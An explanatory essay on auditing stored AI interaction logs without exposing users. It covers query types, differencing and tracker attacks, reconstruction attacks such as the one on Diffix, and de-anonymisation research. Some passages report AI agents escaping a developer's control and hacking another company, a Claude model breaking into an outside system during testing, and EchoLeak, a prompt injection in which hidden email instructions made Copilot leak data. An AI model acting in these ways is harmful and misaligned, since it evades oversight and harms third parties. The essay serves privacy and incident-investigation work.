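# Auditing Logs of AI Interactions Without Enabling Surveillance

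## What AI interaction logs contain and why people want to question them

An interaction log is the stored record of what people type to an AI model and what the model does in reply. The company that runs the model (the provider) usually holds the log. People ask models about symptoms, debts, court cases and their marriages, so a log can be among the most intimate records a company has. It is also often the only detailed evidence of how a model behaved once the public was using it.

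Outsiders increasingly want that evidence. In June, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over user safety. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked for the agents' records, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them by late July, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*.

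An audit query is a question someone asks of a log to check how a model behaved or how people used it. Some audit queries expose the people in the log, and a query's wording alone does not always show whether it will.

### What a log holds

A chatbot log mainly contains the user's prompt and the model's reply. It also contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that the model receives with every conversation), the time, the model version and some identifier for the account and the session. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software keeps about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include fields for the chat history, any tools the model called, and the length of the prompt and reply in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* add an identifier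 for each reply and the name of the model that produced it. The standard recommends recording the lengths and identifiers but makes the messages optional, so a company can follow it without keeping any of the text. An investigator could learn from such a log how long a reply was and which model wrote it, but not whether its advice was dangerous.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Its log is longer and more varied than a chat log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. Such a log holds the web pages the agent read, the reasoning text it produced before acting, the requests it sent to other software, the responses,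 and the results of any safety filters.

Much of the information in these logs is about people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that if agents take over the errands and paperwork that people used to do themselves, information about an agent is close to being information about its user. The logs can also contain information about people who never used the model. For example, an agent that sorts someone's inbox leaves a record of what their friends and colleagues wrote.

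### What investigators look for

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data, learning methods, system prompt, and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool, or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are visible failures in handling the task, such as overlooking or misreading an input, making a bad choice, or carrying it out incorrectly. (They use the term without claiming that agents think as people do.) One incident can involve all three, and each group requires different evidence. In their scheme, a user's prompt helps test only contextual explanations, while reasoning text, the agent's actions, and details such as times and identifiers help test all three.

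Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and public advisories describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The two faults probably need different repairs. An investigator needs the email, the intermediate prompts, the output and the reasoning text to tell which one occurred. Some doubt remains even then, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

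Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely on news articles or voluntary submissions. They can classify an incident by sector and type of harm, but they rarely contain prompts or reasoning text, which companies treat as sensitive. Providers have this material but weak incentives to share what they find in it.

The log is also not enough by itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version began flattering users. OpenAI said that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. No single conversation would have shown this; someone had to compare the model's behaviour with a record of the developers' changes. The Decoder reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators of serious incidents to have complete transcripts and the means to rerun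 the models, interview staff and search training data. Of these sources, the transcripts involve the largest number of private individuals.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to specify what a report should contain when someone attacks an agent. Besides messages and reasoning text, the paper recommends including every read from and write to the agent's memory, the exact arguments the agent passed to each tool and the response, the identity under which it acted, and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. The memory entries matter because an attacker can plant a false note in one session that causes harm in a much later one. Without a record of the write, an investigator would see the agent act on the false note but not where it came from.

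This kind of attack also makes it hard to decide how far back a log should reach. EU law sets a six-month minimum for some systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromise built up in small steps may go unnoticed for longer. They leave open how much activity before and after an incident a provider should record. Chan and colleagues raise a similar problem with harms that emerge slowly. For example, bias in a hiring agent might become apparent only when someone looks across many companies over a long period, and by then the agent may no longer be running.

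One such delay occurred at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. According to SecurityWeek, a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three other incidents but missed a separate batch, which the company came across while gathering material for METR. The search eventually covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These were records of tests, so the privacy of ordinary users was not at stake. But a provider that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the January records by August.

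METR is now investigating these incidents independently, and its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. A wider window improves the chance of finding earlier warning signs, but when the log comes from public use, it also includes more conversations unrelated to the incident.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, accept that this conflict has no clean solution, because the less data a provider collects, the harder it becomes to trace what happened. Their proposed report form has fields for the dates on which an incident began, was discovered and ended, the model version, and the number of users affected, with a box to mark each date or number as known, estimated or unknown. Someone has to search the log to fill in several of these fields, even though they look like modest statistics.

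### Six questions about one incident

An invented case, the dosing example, helps show how audit queries differ. A provider with 10 million users updates its model, and the new version gives 200 of them dangerous advice on drug doses. One of the 200 goes to hospital and complains. A regulator then has six questions.

| | The regulator's question | Kind of audit query |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many users were affected? | Counting |
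| B | How did the weekly numbers change after the update? | Counting |
| C | What kinds of request led to the advice? | Summarising text |
| D | What did the model and the hospitalised user say to each other? | Lookup |
| E | Who are the other affected users, so that someone can warn them? | Search for people |
| F | Who has ever discussed overdosing? | Search for people |

Questions A and B are count queries, which means the answer is a number or a series of numbers. The true answer to A is 200, or one user in 50,000. B also requires conversations from before the update, when nothing had yet gone wrong, because the regulator needs a baseline. To answer either question, a person or a program must read many conversations, even though the regulator sees none of them.

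Question C needs a written answer. The provider's engineers can do little with the number 200, but they could act on a finding that the bad advice came mostly when parents asked how to scale down an adult dose (this detail is also invented). Such a summary draws on many conversations and can repeat an unusual remark from one of them.

Question D is a lookup, which means opening a conversation that a known incident, complaint or account identifies. Lookups are routine. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation identifier, which staff can use to find the right records. Lookups also matter even where automatic monitoring exists. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. For harms like the one in the dosing example, a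 complaint may well be how anyone finds out.

Questions E and F are searches for people. They start from a description of what someone said or did and return the people who match it, whereas a lookup starts from a known case and returns what the user and the model said. E is meant to protect 199 users who may still be following advice that could hurt them. F would return nurses, novelists, worried parents and people who were thinking of suicide, most of whom the faulty update never affected. But E and F are technically the same operation with different descriptions, so anyone who builds a tool to answer E has built most of a tool to answer F.

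Chan and colleagues proposed a related way to grade access in 2024. They distinguish aggregate statistics, records stripped of identity, and identifiable records. They also distinguish full access, approved searches, and requests for specified records with a compelling reason. Their scheme grades access by how much an investigator receives, but what the investigator had to know beforehand also matters for the people in the log, so lookup and search should be treated separately even when each returns a single record.

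### When an interface becomes a surveillance oracle

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers a certain type of question. A surveillance oracle is an interface that lets its user learn what a person they choose discussed with a model, either directly or by combining answers.

A surveillance oracle differs from an ordinary lookup because its user can choose whom to look up. A regulator who can open only the conversation attached to the hospital complaint has no such choice, but if the same screen accepts any account name, it is a surveillance oracle, however rarely anyone abuses it. An interface can also be one without displaying any conversations, if it reveals that a particular colleague once asked about overdosing. A full answer to question F would let its reader check any colleague against the list.

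Combining answers is the less obvious way to learn about an individual. Suppose the regulator's interface returns only counts. Someone asks how many users received the dangerous advice and gets 200, then asks again with one named account excluded and gets 199. Neither count identifies anyone, but together they show that the account's owner received the advice.

A log makes a surveillance oracle possible, since somebody can always add an interface later, but the log alone is not one. A leak is a different kind of failure, because rules about permitted queries don't bind whoever holds the leaked copy. That person can also build their own oracle from it.

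Live monitoring software checks each exchange as it takes place and blocks or flags anything that breaks a rule. Chan and colleagues stress that this requires no stored log, and compare it to a filter that deletes abusive messages in a chat application without archiving the chats. However, a monitor catches only what it can recognise at the time. One with no rule about drug doses would have let all 200 replies through, and without a stored log nobody could have examined them afterwards.

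Several parties could misuse an interface to a log. An insider, such as an employee of the provider or the regulator, has a legitimate login and could use it to look up a former partner. An official with authority could demand the answer to question F for reasons that have little to do with patients. Chan and colleagues warn that governments, and the companies that run agents, may use agent records for excessive surveillance. A thief who steals an insider's login can ask whatever the insider could ask. Agent records may also give the thief access to other systems, because the records that Pustozerova and colleagues want for investigations include the authentication tokens an agent used, which can open those systems if they are still valid.

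The fourth party is an outsider who sees only published results and combines them with side information, meaning what they already know about someone from other sources. An employer who knows which week an employee fell ill might learn something from weekly figures for a small town. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a more active version, in which an attacker files carefully constructed incident reports and combines them with public totals to infer details of a competitor's incident.

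A safeguard against one of these parties may be useless against another. Better passwords hinder a thief but not an official with lawful access. Protection against the outsider has to be built into the published answers, for example through differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect them. The regulator in the dosing example has a good reason to ask most of its six questions, A to F, and the provider still has to decide which to allow, to whom, and with what protection.

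## Why removing names, hiding small groups and refusing queries are not enough

A provider that wants to answer a regulator without exposing its users would probably start by removing names, withholding results about small groups, and refusing questions that could single someone out. Statistical agencies have used versions of these measures for decades. Each stops some misuse but has a known workaround.

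### Removing names

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users so that researchers could study them. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number. But all of a person's searches carried the same number, and people search for their own town, their relatives and their illnesses. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one woman from her searches. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it.

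Tracing someone this way used to take a skilled person a lot of time. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the job to an AI agent that could search the web. They discarded AOL search histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The agent named ten people, and the researchers found public evidence to support each match. Since they chose promising histories, the result can't be used to estimate what share of people in the whole file could be identified.

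Conversations with a model can reveal more than searches, because the model asks follow-up questions and people answer them. But many conversations still contain too little information to identify the user. When Ko and colleagues masked the names in 30 personal ChatGPT conversations, the agent identified only one person, from a group of at most 12 possible users.

Several teams have tried to identify people in the same set of 1,250 interviews, in which professionals tell an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had a model search for the publications. The model found the right publication for six of them, taking about four minutes and costing under 50 cents per interview.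 Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so point to one person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) named nine of 33 scientists.

The share is much lower across all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43 matches (3.4%), counting a match only if the model named the same person in at least three of four runs. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches, but includes cases where the search identified only a small group, such as a paper's authors. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true identities, so all these figures depend on the researchers' judgement.

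Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. The five best model set-ups with web search each named the right person in 47–48% of them. The researchers then took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. Average success fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still named the right person in 85% of the interviews, because a job, a project and a range of dates can identify someone without those names.

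Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and cut average success to 34%. The false details might be acceptable in a study of how people use AI, but in the dosing example they could ruin the evidence, because a regulator can't judge whether advice was dangerous if someone has changed the patient's age or the drug.

These success rates would probably be lower for an ordinary log. Wen and Li drew their subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves publicly, and professors were far easier to identify than actors. In a larger test, an agent built by Lermen and colleagues identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at $1–4 each. All 338 had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links before the test, but these users may not have been trying to stay anonymous.

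*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) uses real chatbot logs to test a slightly different risk, that an attacker who already has some of a person's conversations could match new, unnamed ones to that person. The attack correctly matched at least one conversation for about 50–75% of coding-agent users, though there were only about 30 of them, and for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. At the same settings, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of people whose earlier conversations the attacker did not have. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their authors made almost no difference.

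An unnamed conversation can also reveal things its author never stated. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people described themselves. A model predicted each person's country and gender from the remaining messages, scoring 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it misclassified half of the women as men, apparently because it associated technical topics with men. Someone who used such predictions to identify a colleague among the 200 affected users could easily accuse the wrong person.

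Anthropic told Li that its interviewees had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Chatbot users whose conversations end up in an incident investigation usually have not agreed to any such release. Removing names is still worthwhile because it stops an investigator from recognising a neighbour by accident, but the provider should still treat the redacted conversations as personal data.

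### Hiding small groups

A count, such as the answer to question A, seems safer to release than a transcript. A minimum group size is meant to keep it safe by withholding any result that covers fewer than a set number of people or conversations.

Suppose the interface in the dosing example returns only counts and withholds any below 20 (an invented limit, like the rest of the case). An employee of the regulator wants to know whether a colleague received the dangerous advice. The interface does not accept account names, but it accepts descriptions, and the employee knows the colleague's village, age and the day she opened her account. If the employee asks how many affected users fit that description, the interface returns nothing, because the count is below 20. But the employee can still subtract one count from another, as with the named account earlier. The interface returns the total number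 of affected users (200) and the number who do *not* fit the description (199), because both are above the limit. The difference shows that one affected user fits the description. That user is the colleague if the description fits nobody else, which the employee can check by asking how many users the provider has (10,000,000) and how many do not fit the description (9,999,999).

This is called a differencing attack. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes it as the standard weakness of hiding small counts. Asghar and Kaafar studied the rules behind the Australian statistics bureau's online census tool, which hides small counts and changes the others by small random amounts. On artificial data, they recovered even the hidden counts by averaging the answers to many queries. This method is related to the reconstruction attacks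 that use thousands of noisy answers.

A reader can sometimes recover a hidden number from a single published table. Anthropic has a tool that sorts samples of conversations into groups and drops any group below a minimum size. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations for which the tool reports 70% low frustration and 29% medium. The tool omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can subtract to find that it contains one conversation.

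Anthropic does not count working out a hidden number by subtraction as a privacy harm unless it reveals a fact about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That seems reasonable when the 100 conversations come from strangers around the world, but less so if they all come from one clinic, where the staff might guess who had been having a terrible week. The usual fix is to hide a second number so that the subtraction no longer works, but that also withholds harmless information from the reader.

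A provider might try to stop differencing by refusing queries about very large groups, such as "everyone except one person", as well as very small ones. *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed in 1979 that this fails too. Its example is an imaginary college with 12 people, whose database answers questions only about groups of two to ten. The questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to learn her salary. The database gives the total salary of the five women as $90,000 and that of the four women who are not computer science professors as $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

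The group of four is a tracker, meaning a permitted group that lets the questioner work out a forbidden answer. This one works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for anyone in the database. In the imaginary college, the seven men can serve as one:

1. The questioner counts everyone who is a man *or* fits Dodd's description, and gets 8.
2. The questioner counts everyone who is a woman *or* fits Dodd's description, and gets 5.
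3. The questioner adds these to get 13 and subtracts the 12 people in the college, which leaves 1.

The two counts together include Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the count for the whole college leaves only her. If the questioner asks for total salaries instead of counts, the same steps give her salary, $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

In general, let *C* be the description of the target, *T* the tracker and *q* the answer to a query. Then

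*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(*T*) − *q*(not *T*).

If the database covers *n* people and refuses queries about groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people can be a general tracker.

Raising the minimum does little to prevent this. Suppose the provider in the dosing example raised it from 20 to 2 million, out of 10 million users. Any group of 4 to 6 million users, such as everyone who joined before a certain date, would still work as a tracker. The interface would refuse question A because 200 is below the minimum. But the employee could define *C* as "fits the colleague's description and received the dangerous advice", ask four permitted questions, and learn whether the colleague was affected.

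Denning and colleagues concluded that almost every database has a general tracker, usually one that is easy to find. But the attack needs exact answers, records that stay the same between queries, and freedom to combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A provider that publishes one fixed table doesn't give readers that freedom. They can still subtract one entry from another, but the provider can look for such combinations before publishing.

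### Refusing dangerous queries

An interface could also remember every question it has answered and refuse any new one that would complete an attack. Computer scientists call this query auditing, where "auditing" means checking the questions, not the AI model. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe the task as deciding whether a new answer would reveal something when combined with earlier ones. With this approach, the interface can give exact answers to the questions it doesn't refuse.

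However, a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose a log records how many times three fictional colleagues, Ana, Ben and Carla, each asked about overdosing. The interface refuses a question only when the answer would reveal one person's exact number. Someone asks for the highest number among the three and gets 9, then asks for the highest among Ana and Ben.

If the true answer is 9, the interface can safely give it, since Carla's number could still be anything from 0 to 9. If the true answer is lower, Carla must be the one with 9, so the interface refuses. But it refuses only in this case, so to a questioner who knows the rule, the refusal reveals Carla's number as clearly as the answer would have. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) describes the same problem for tables of individual records that have been made less precise.

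*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a solution in which the interface must decide whether to refuse by using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the true answer. The questioner has the same information and could work out the decision alone, or "simulate" it, so they learn nothing new from a refusal. In the example, some possible answers to the second question would expose Carla, so the interface would refuse whether or not the true answer was one of them.

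However, the interface also refuses when the answer would have been harmless. Suppose an outside researcher has already asked how many affected users do not fit a certain description, and the answer was 199. Unknown to the researcher, the description fits only one user. If the regulator now asks question A, the answer of 200 would show that this user was affected, so the interface must refuse the most basic question about the incident. Keeping a separate history for each questioner would avoid this, but then two people could each ask one of the questions and compare answers.

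Logs also make it harder to decide which queries to refuse. In the standard version of the problem, the questioner specifies which people a query covers, and only their values are secret. But when someone queries a log for the number of users who discussed overdosing, the identities of those users are secret. To check whether two such queries differ by one person, the interface would have to run both and compare the results, so its decision would depend on the secret data. A provider could avoid this by allowing only queries about fixed categories, such as region and week, but the log would lose much of the flexibility that makes it useful.

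Even a careful check may take too long. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlörer noted that proving nobody can work out a hidden statistic exactly from the permitted ones is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and the time needed can grow enormously as the tables grow. They thought a database would have to do this work before it answered any questions, and that even this was impractical for most uses. The result concerns the hardest cases, so a provider may still be able to check a small set of tables. But a log that accepts questions in ordinary English has a very rich query language, and Asghar and Kaafar warn that a rich enough language may make it impossible to write a program that does the auditing at all.

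The check also covers only what the interface has released, and the interface cannot detect what else each questioner knows. For example, if a count covers two people and one of them is the questioner, the questioner can subtract themselves and learn about the other.

### When these rules are enough

All three rules take little effort to apply, and most people who misuse a log will not be experts in differencing. A curious employee who types in a colleague's description, gets no result and gives up has learned nothing. The permitted answers also stay exact, so a regulator can easily use and explain them. The rules can be enough when outsiders see only a few results, cannot choose follow-up questions, and are unlikely to learn anything sensitive about someone they could identify.

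Anthropic tried to create such conditions when it let three outside research groups study how people use Claude. The researchers proposed questions, but Anthropic ran them and reviewed the resulting groups of conversations. Each study used a new random sample of about 250,000 conversations, so nobody could subtract one study's results from another's. Anthropic then gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify someone from the results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

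This is good evidence that simple rules can work for a carefully managed release, but weaker evidence that they would work for an interface that a regulator can query repeatedly. The specialists could examine only the published results, not run their own queries.

Sampling also works better for studying common behaviour than for detecting rare incidents. A random sample of 250,000 of the provider's 10 million users would contain, on average, only five of the 200 who received the dangerous advice. With a minimum group size of 20, the regulator would almost certainly not see this group.

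## Reconstruction attacks: how many accurate answers expose the records

Differencing works because the answers are exact. A provider could add a small random error, or noise, to every count, so that the 200 affected users in the dosing example might be reported as 197 or 204. The regulator would lose very little, and subtracting one answer from another would no longer show whether a particular colleague was among the 200. But someone who can ask enough questions can still combine the noisy answers to work out nearly everyone's record. Dinur and Nissim calculated how much noise it takes to prevent such a reconstruction attack in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003).

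### Finding records that fit the answers

The database holds one secret value, 1 or 0, for each of *n* people. In a log, 1 might mean that the user has asked about overdosing. The attacker knows who the people are, picks any group of them, and asks how many have a 1. The interface returns a number within *E* of the true count.

Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group. A computer then tries every possible list of 1s and 0s until it finds one whose counts all lie within *E* of the answers. Such a list must exist, because the true list fits. The computer may stop at a different list, but that list is wrong about at most 4*E* people:

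1. Consider everyone whose true value is 0. Their true count is 0, so the interface's answer for this group is at most *E*.
2. The computer's list gives the group a count within *E* of that answer, which means at most 2*E*. So the list wrongly gives a 1 to at most 2*E* people.
3. Now consider everyone whose true value is 1, and suppose there are *k* of them. The answer for this group is at least *k* − *E*, and the list's count is at least *k* − 2*E*. So the list wrongly gives a 0 to at most 2*E* people.
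4. Together, these make at most 4*E* mistakes.

The attacker doesn't know who belongs to these two groups, but has asked about every possible group, so the answers cover both. With 10,000 people and answers that are off by at most 10, the attacker gets at least 9,960 of their records right.

An invented example with four users shows how inaccurate answers can still reveal the records. Ana and Ben have asked about overdosing, and Carla and Dan have not. The attacker knows that each answer may be off by one.

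| Group | Answer | Possible true counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Ana, Ben, Dan | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Ana, Carla, Dan | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Ben, Carla, Dan | 0 | 0 or 1 |

If Carla had asked about overdosing, the last two rows would mean that nobody else had, so the true count in the top row would be 1, which is too low. Carla therefore did not ask, and the same reasoning shows that Dan did not either. For the top row to fit, both Ana and Ben must have asked. This is the only list that fits the four answers, even though all four were wrong.

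The errors in this example happen to help the attacker. If the interface had returned the exact counts (2, 2, 1 and 1), an attacker who allowed for errors of one would still have had ten of the 16 possible lists left. An error of one is large when there are only four people, so the 4*E* limit guarantees nothing here. The limit becomes useful when the database is much larger than the error.

### Getting by with fewer questions

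Nobody can ask about every group in a database of realistic size, since even 73 people form more than 9 sextillion groups. Dinur and Nissim therefore also studied an attacker who asks about far fewer groups, chosen at random and each containing about half of the people. They found that the attack still works if the error is well below √*n*, the square root of the number of people.

The square root comes from the way mistakes cancel. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about *w* people, with as many false 1s as false 0s. In a random half of the database, most of these mistakes cancel, and the list's count typically differs from the true count by about half of √*w*. If *w* is a sizeable share of *n*, this gap is comparable to √*n*, so noise much smaller than √*n* can't hide it. Each new random group gives the attacker another chance to rule the list out.

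Trying every list takes too long, so the attacker uses a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the best values for many unknowns under simple constraints. The attacker lets each person's value be anything from 0 to 1, finds the values that best fit the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) reports that the original attack needed roughly *n* log *n* random questions, where *n* is the number of people. Later researchers reduced this to a fixed multiple of *n* and showed that the attack still works when a small share of the answers are wildly wrong. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues) gives a version with explicit numbers, which uses 2*n* specially designed groups. For 10,000 people, 20,000 answers that are each off by at most 5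 would let an attacker get at least 96% of the secrets right.

The attacker can also target only part of the database. Dwork and colleagues point out that someone interested in one extended family can ask only about its members. Then *n* is the size of the family, so the attack needs far fewer questions.

### The attack on Diffix

Diffix is a commercial system that sits between an analyst and a database. Its makers, including the company Aircloak, designed it to answer unlimited counting questions with little noise. It suppressed small counts and banned "or" in questions. It also used "sticky" noise, which gave the same question the same error every time, so nobody could remove the error by repeating the question and averaging the answers. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

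Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a certain status. To ask fewer questions, they focused on 73 clients whose numbers fell in one range.

Cohen and Nissim's main difficulty was choosing random groups of clients. Diffix added more noise for each extra condition in a question, so listing many client numbers would have made the answer useless. They instead multiplied each client number by a prime, raised the product to a power, and selected clients by one digit of the result. This needed only one short condition, and the selection was unrelated to the clients' loans. They made 3,500 such questions by changing the prime, the power and the digit.

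Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to these answers, so about two-thirds of them were within 4 of the truth. The linear program correctly recovered the status of all 73 loans. It did the same for ranges of 110, 130 and 142 clients, again with 3,500 questions each.

They then simulated the attack to test how much it depended on these conditions. With 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. With 2,550 questions, accuracy fell below 99% when the noise's standard deviation reached 5 and below 95% when it reached 7. Each calculation took under four seconds on a laptop. Another simulation, which started without the client numbers, found 11 of the 12 in use among 100 possible numbers, with no false alarms.

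Attackers interested in one person may need far fewer questions. Part of Diffix's noise depended on exactly which people matched a question, so a change in the noise could reveal a change in the group. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues used this to infer private facts in four real datasets (*When the Signal is in the Noise*, 2018). One version of their attack needed at most 32 questions per person, covered 55% of the people and was right 92% of the time. A limit of 1,000 questions would have kept Cohen and Nissim's attack from being as accurate as it was, but it would not have stopped this one.

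### Membership attacks

A membership attack, or tracing attack, tries to establish only whether someone's data is in a dataset, but that alone can be sensitive. If the provider published a detailed statistical profile of the 200 users who received the dangerous advice, anyone who could use it to work out that a colleague was in the dataset would know that the colleague had received that advice.

Dwork and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2008, in which researchers compared a person's DNA with the published averages from a genetic study and with those of the general population, one genetic marker at a time. Each participant in a study pulls its averages very slightly towards their own DNA. No single marker shows clearly whether someone took part, but the small differences add up over many markers. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, which fund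 such studies, changed their rules on access to these statistics.

The number of averages an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of people in the dataset. This attack is therefore a concern when a profile of the 200 users covers hundreds of unrelated characteristics, and much less of a concern when it covers five or six. It also works on noisy averages, although it may then trace only some of the people. OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, notes that membership attacks can be used as part of reconstruction, since an attacker who can test one person can test others too.

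### Taking away the choice of groups

The linear-program attack on Diffix depended on being able to pick near-random groups of people. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call the basic requirement the ability to "name rows", which ordinary counting questions do not seem to allow. An attacker can get round this by selecting people through an arbitrary calculation on their records, as Cohen and Nissim did. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues considered such a calculation unlikely to appear in a typical statistical publication.

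The makers of Diffix eventually removed this power. Aircloak reported in 2018 that it had fixed the weaknesses, and *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a much simpler version that followed. Its users can request a table of counts by, for example, age group and gender, but cannot write a condition that selects particular people. The mode for untrusted analysts lets them group text only by its opening characters, while the mode for trusted analysts allows any stretch of characters and therefore many more ways to divide people up.

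Francis and colleagues ran reconstruction attacks against both modes and scored them from 0 (no better than a statistical guess) to 1 (always right). In the untrusted mode, an attacker who already knew half of the secrets never scored above 0.2 on the rest, and one who knew all but the last never scored above 0.5. In the trusted mode, some of the attacks were very effective, especially when the table contained long random identifiers that an attacker could split in different ways.

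The comparison is good evidence that the choice of groups matters, because the two modes differ only in the questions they allow. It is weaker evidence that the untrusted mode is safe in general, because the designers tested their own system against the attacks they knew of. One of these attacks, which combined counts across several columns, was so slow that they could try it only on small tables. Some runs recovered a table perfectly and others did worse than guessing, though an attacker could not have told which runs had succeeded.

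A fixed set of questions can also expose the records if it is long enough. Suppose an agency publishes tables showing how a secret relates to every pair or every trio of other characteristics. These many overlapping tables can have the same effect as questions about randomly chosen groups. Dwork and colleagues report that reconstruction becomes possible once the number of published figures exceeds the number of people by some constant factor.

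### The dispute over the US census

The Census Bureau published the 2010 US census as a fixed set of tables containing more than 150 billion statistics. Many of these described individual census blocks, the smallest areas on the bureau's maps. Before producing the tables, the bureau swapped some households' records between areas to protect their privacy.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tried to rebuild the individual records behind the tables. For example, in a South Dakota block with one resident, one table gives that person's race, another their sex and age group, and a third whether they are Hispanic, so combining the three gives the whole record. For larger blocks, a computer searches for a set of records that matches every table. The team used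 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent figures for 309 million people, or roughly 16 per person.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to the Bureau's earlier account of this work, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each links different records to different people, so finding one proves little. Abowd and colleagues, who had begun to study a similar concern in 2019, calculated how far any two reconstructions of a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, no two reconstructions could differ, at least with ages sorted into 38 groups. Anyone can check this from the published tables. The objection still partly applies to the other 211 million people, but even for them the tables determine everyone's sex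 and age group and leave only race and ethnicity partly uncertain. Across the whole country, no more than about 20% of the records could differ between reconstructions.

Another objection is that the attack did no better than a simple guess. The Bureau had measured success by how often an attacker who knew someone's address, age and sex could work out their race and ethnicity. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) compared this with assuming that everyone belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block. Both methods were right 75% of the time, but the guess covered 98% of people, compared with 85% for the attack, and required only an address. The guess worked just as well on a version of the data with the Bureau's new noise. Francis, who also designed Diffix, concluded that the Bureau had no compelling evidence that it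 needed the new method.

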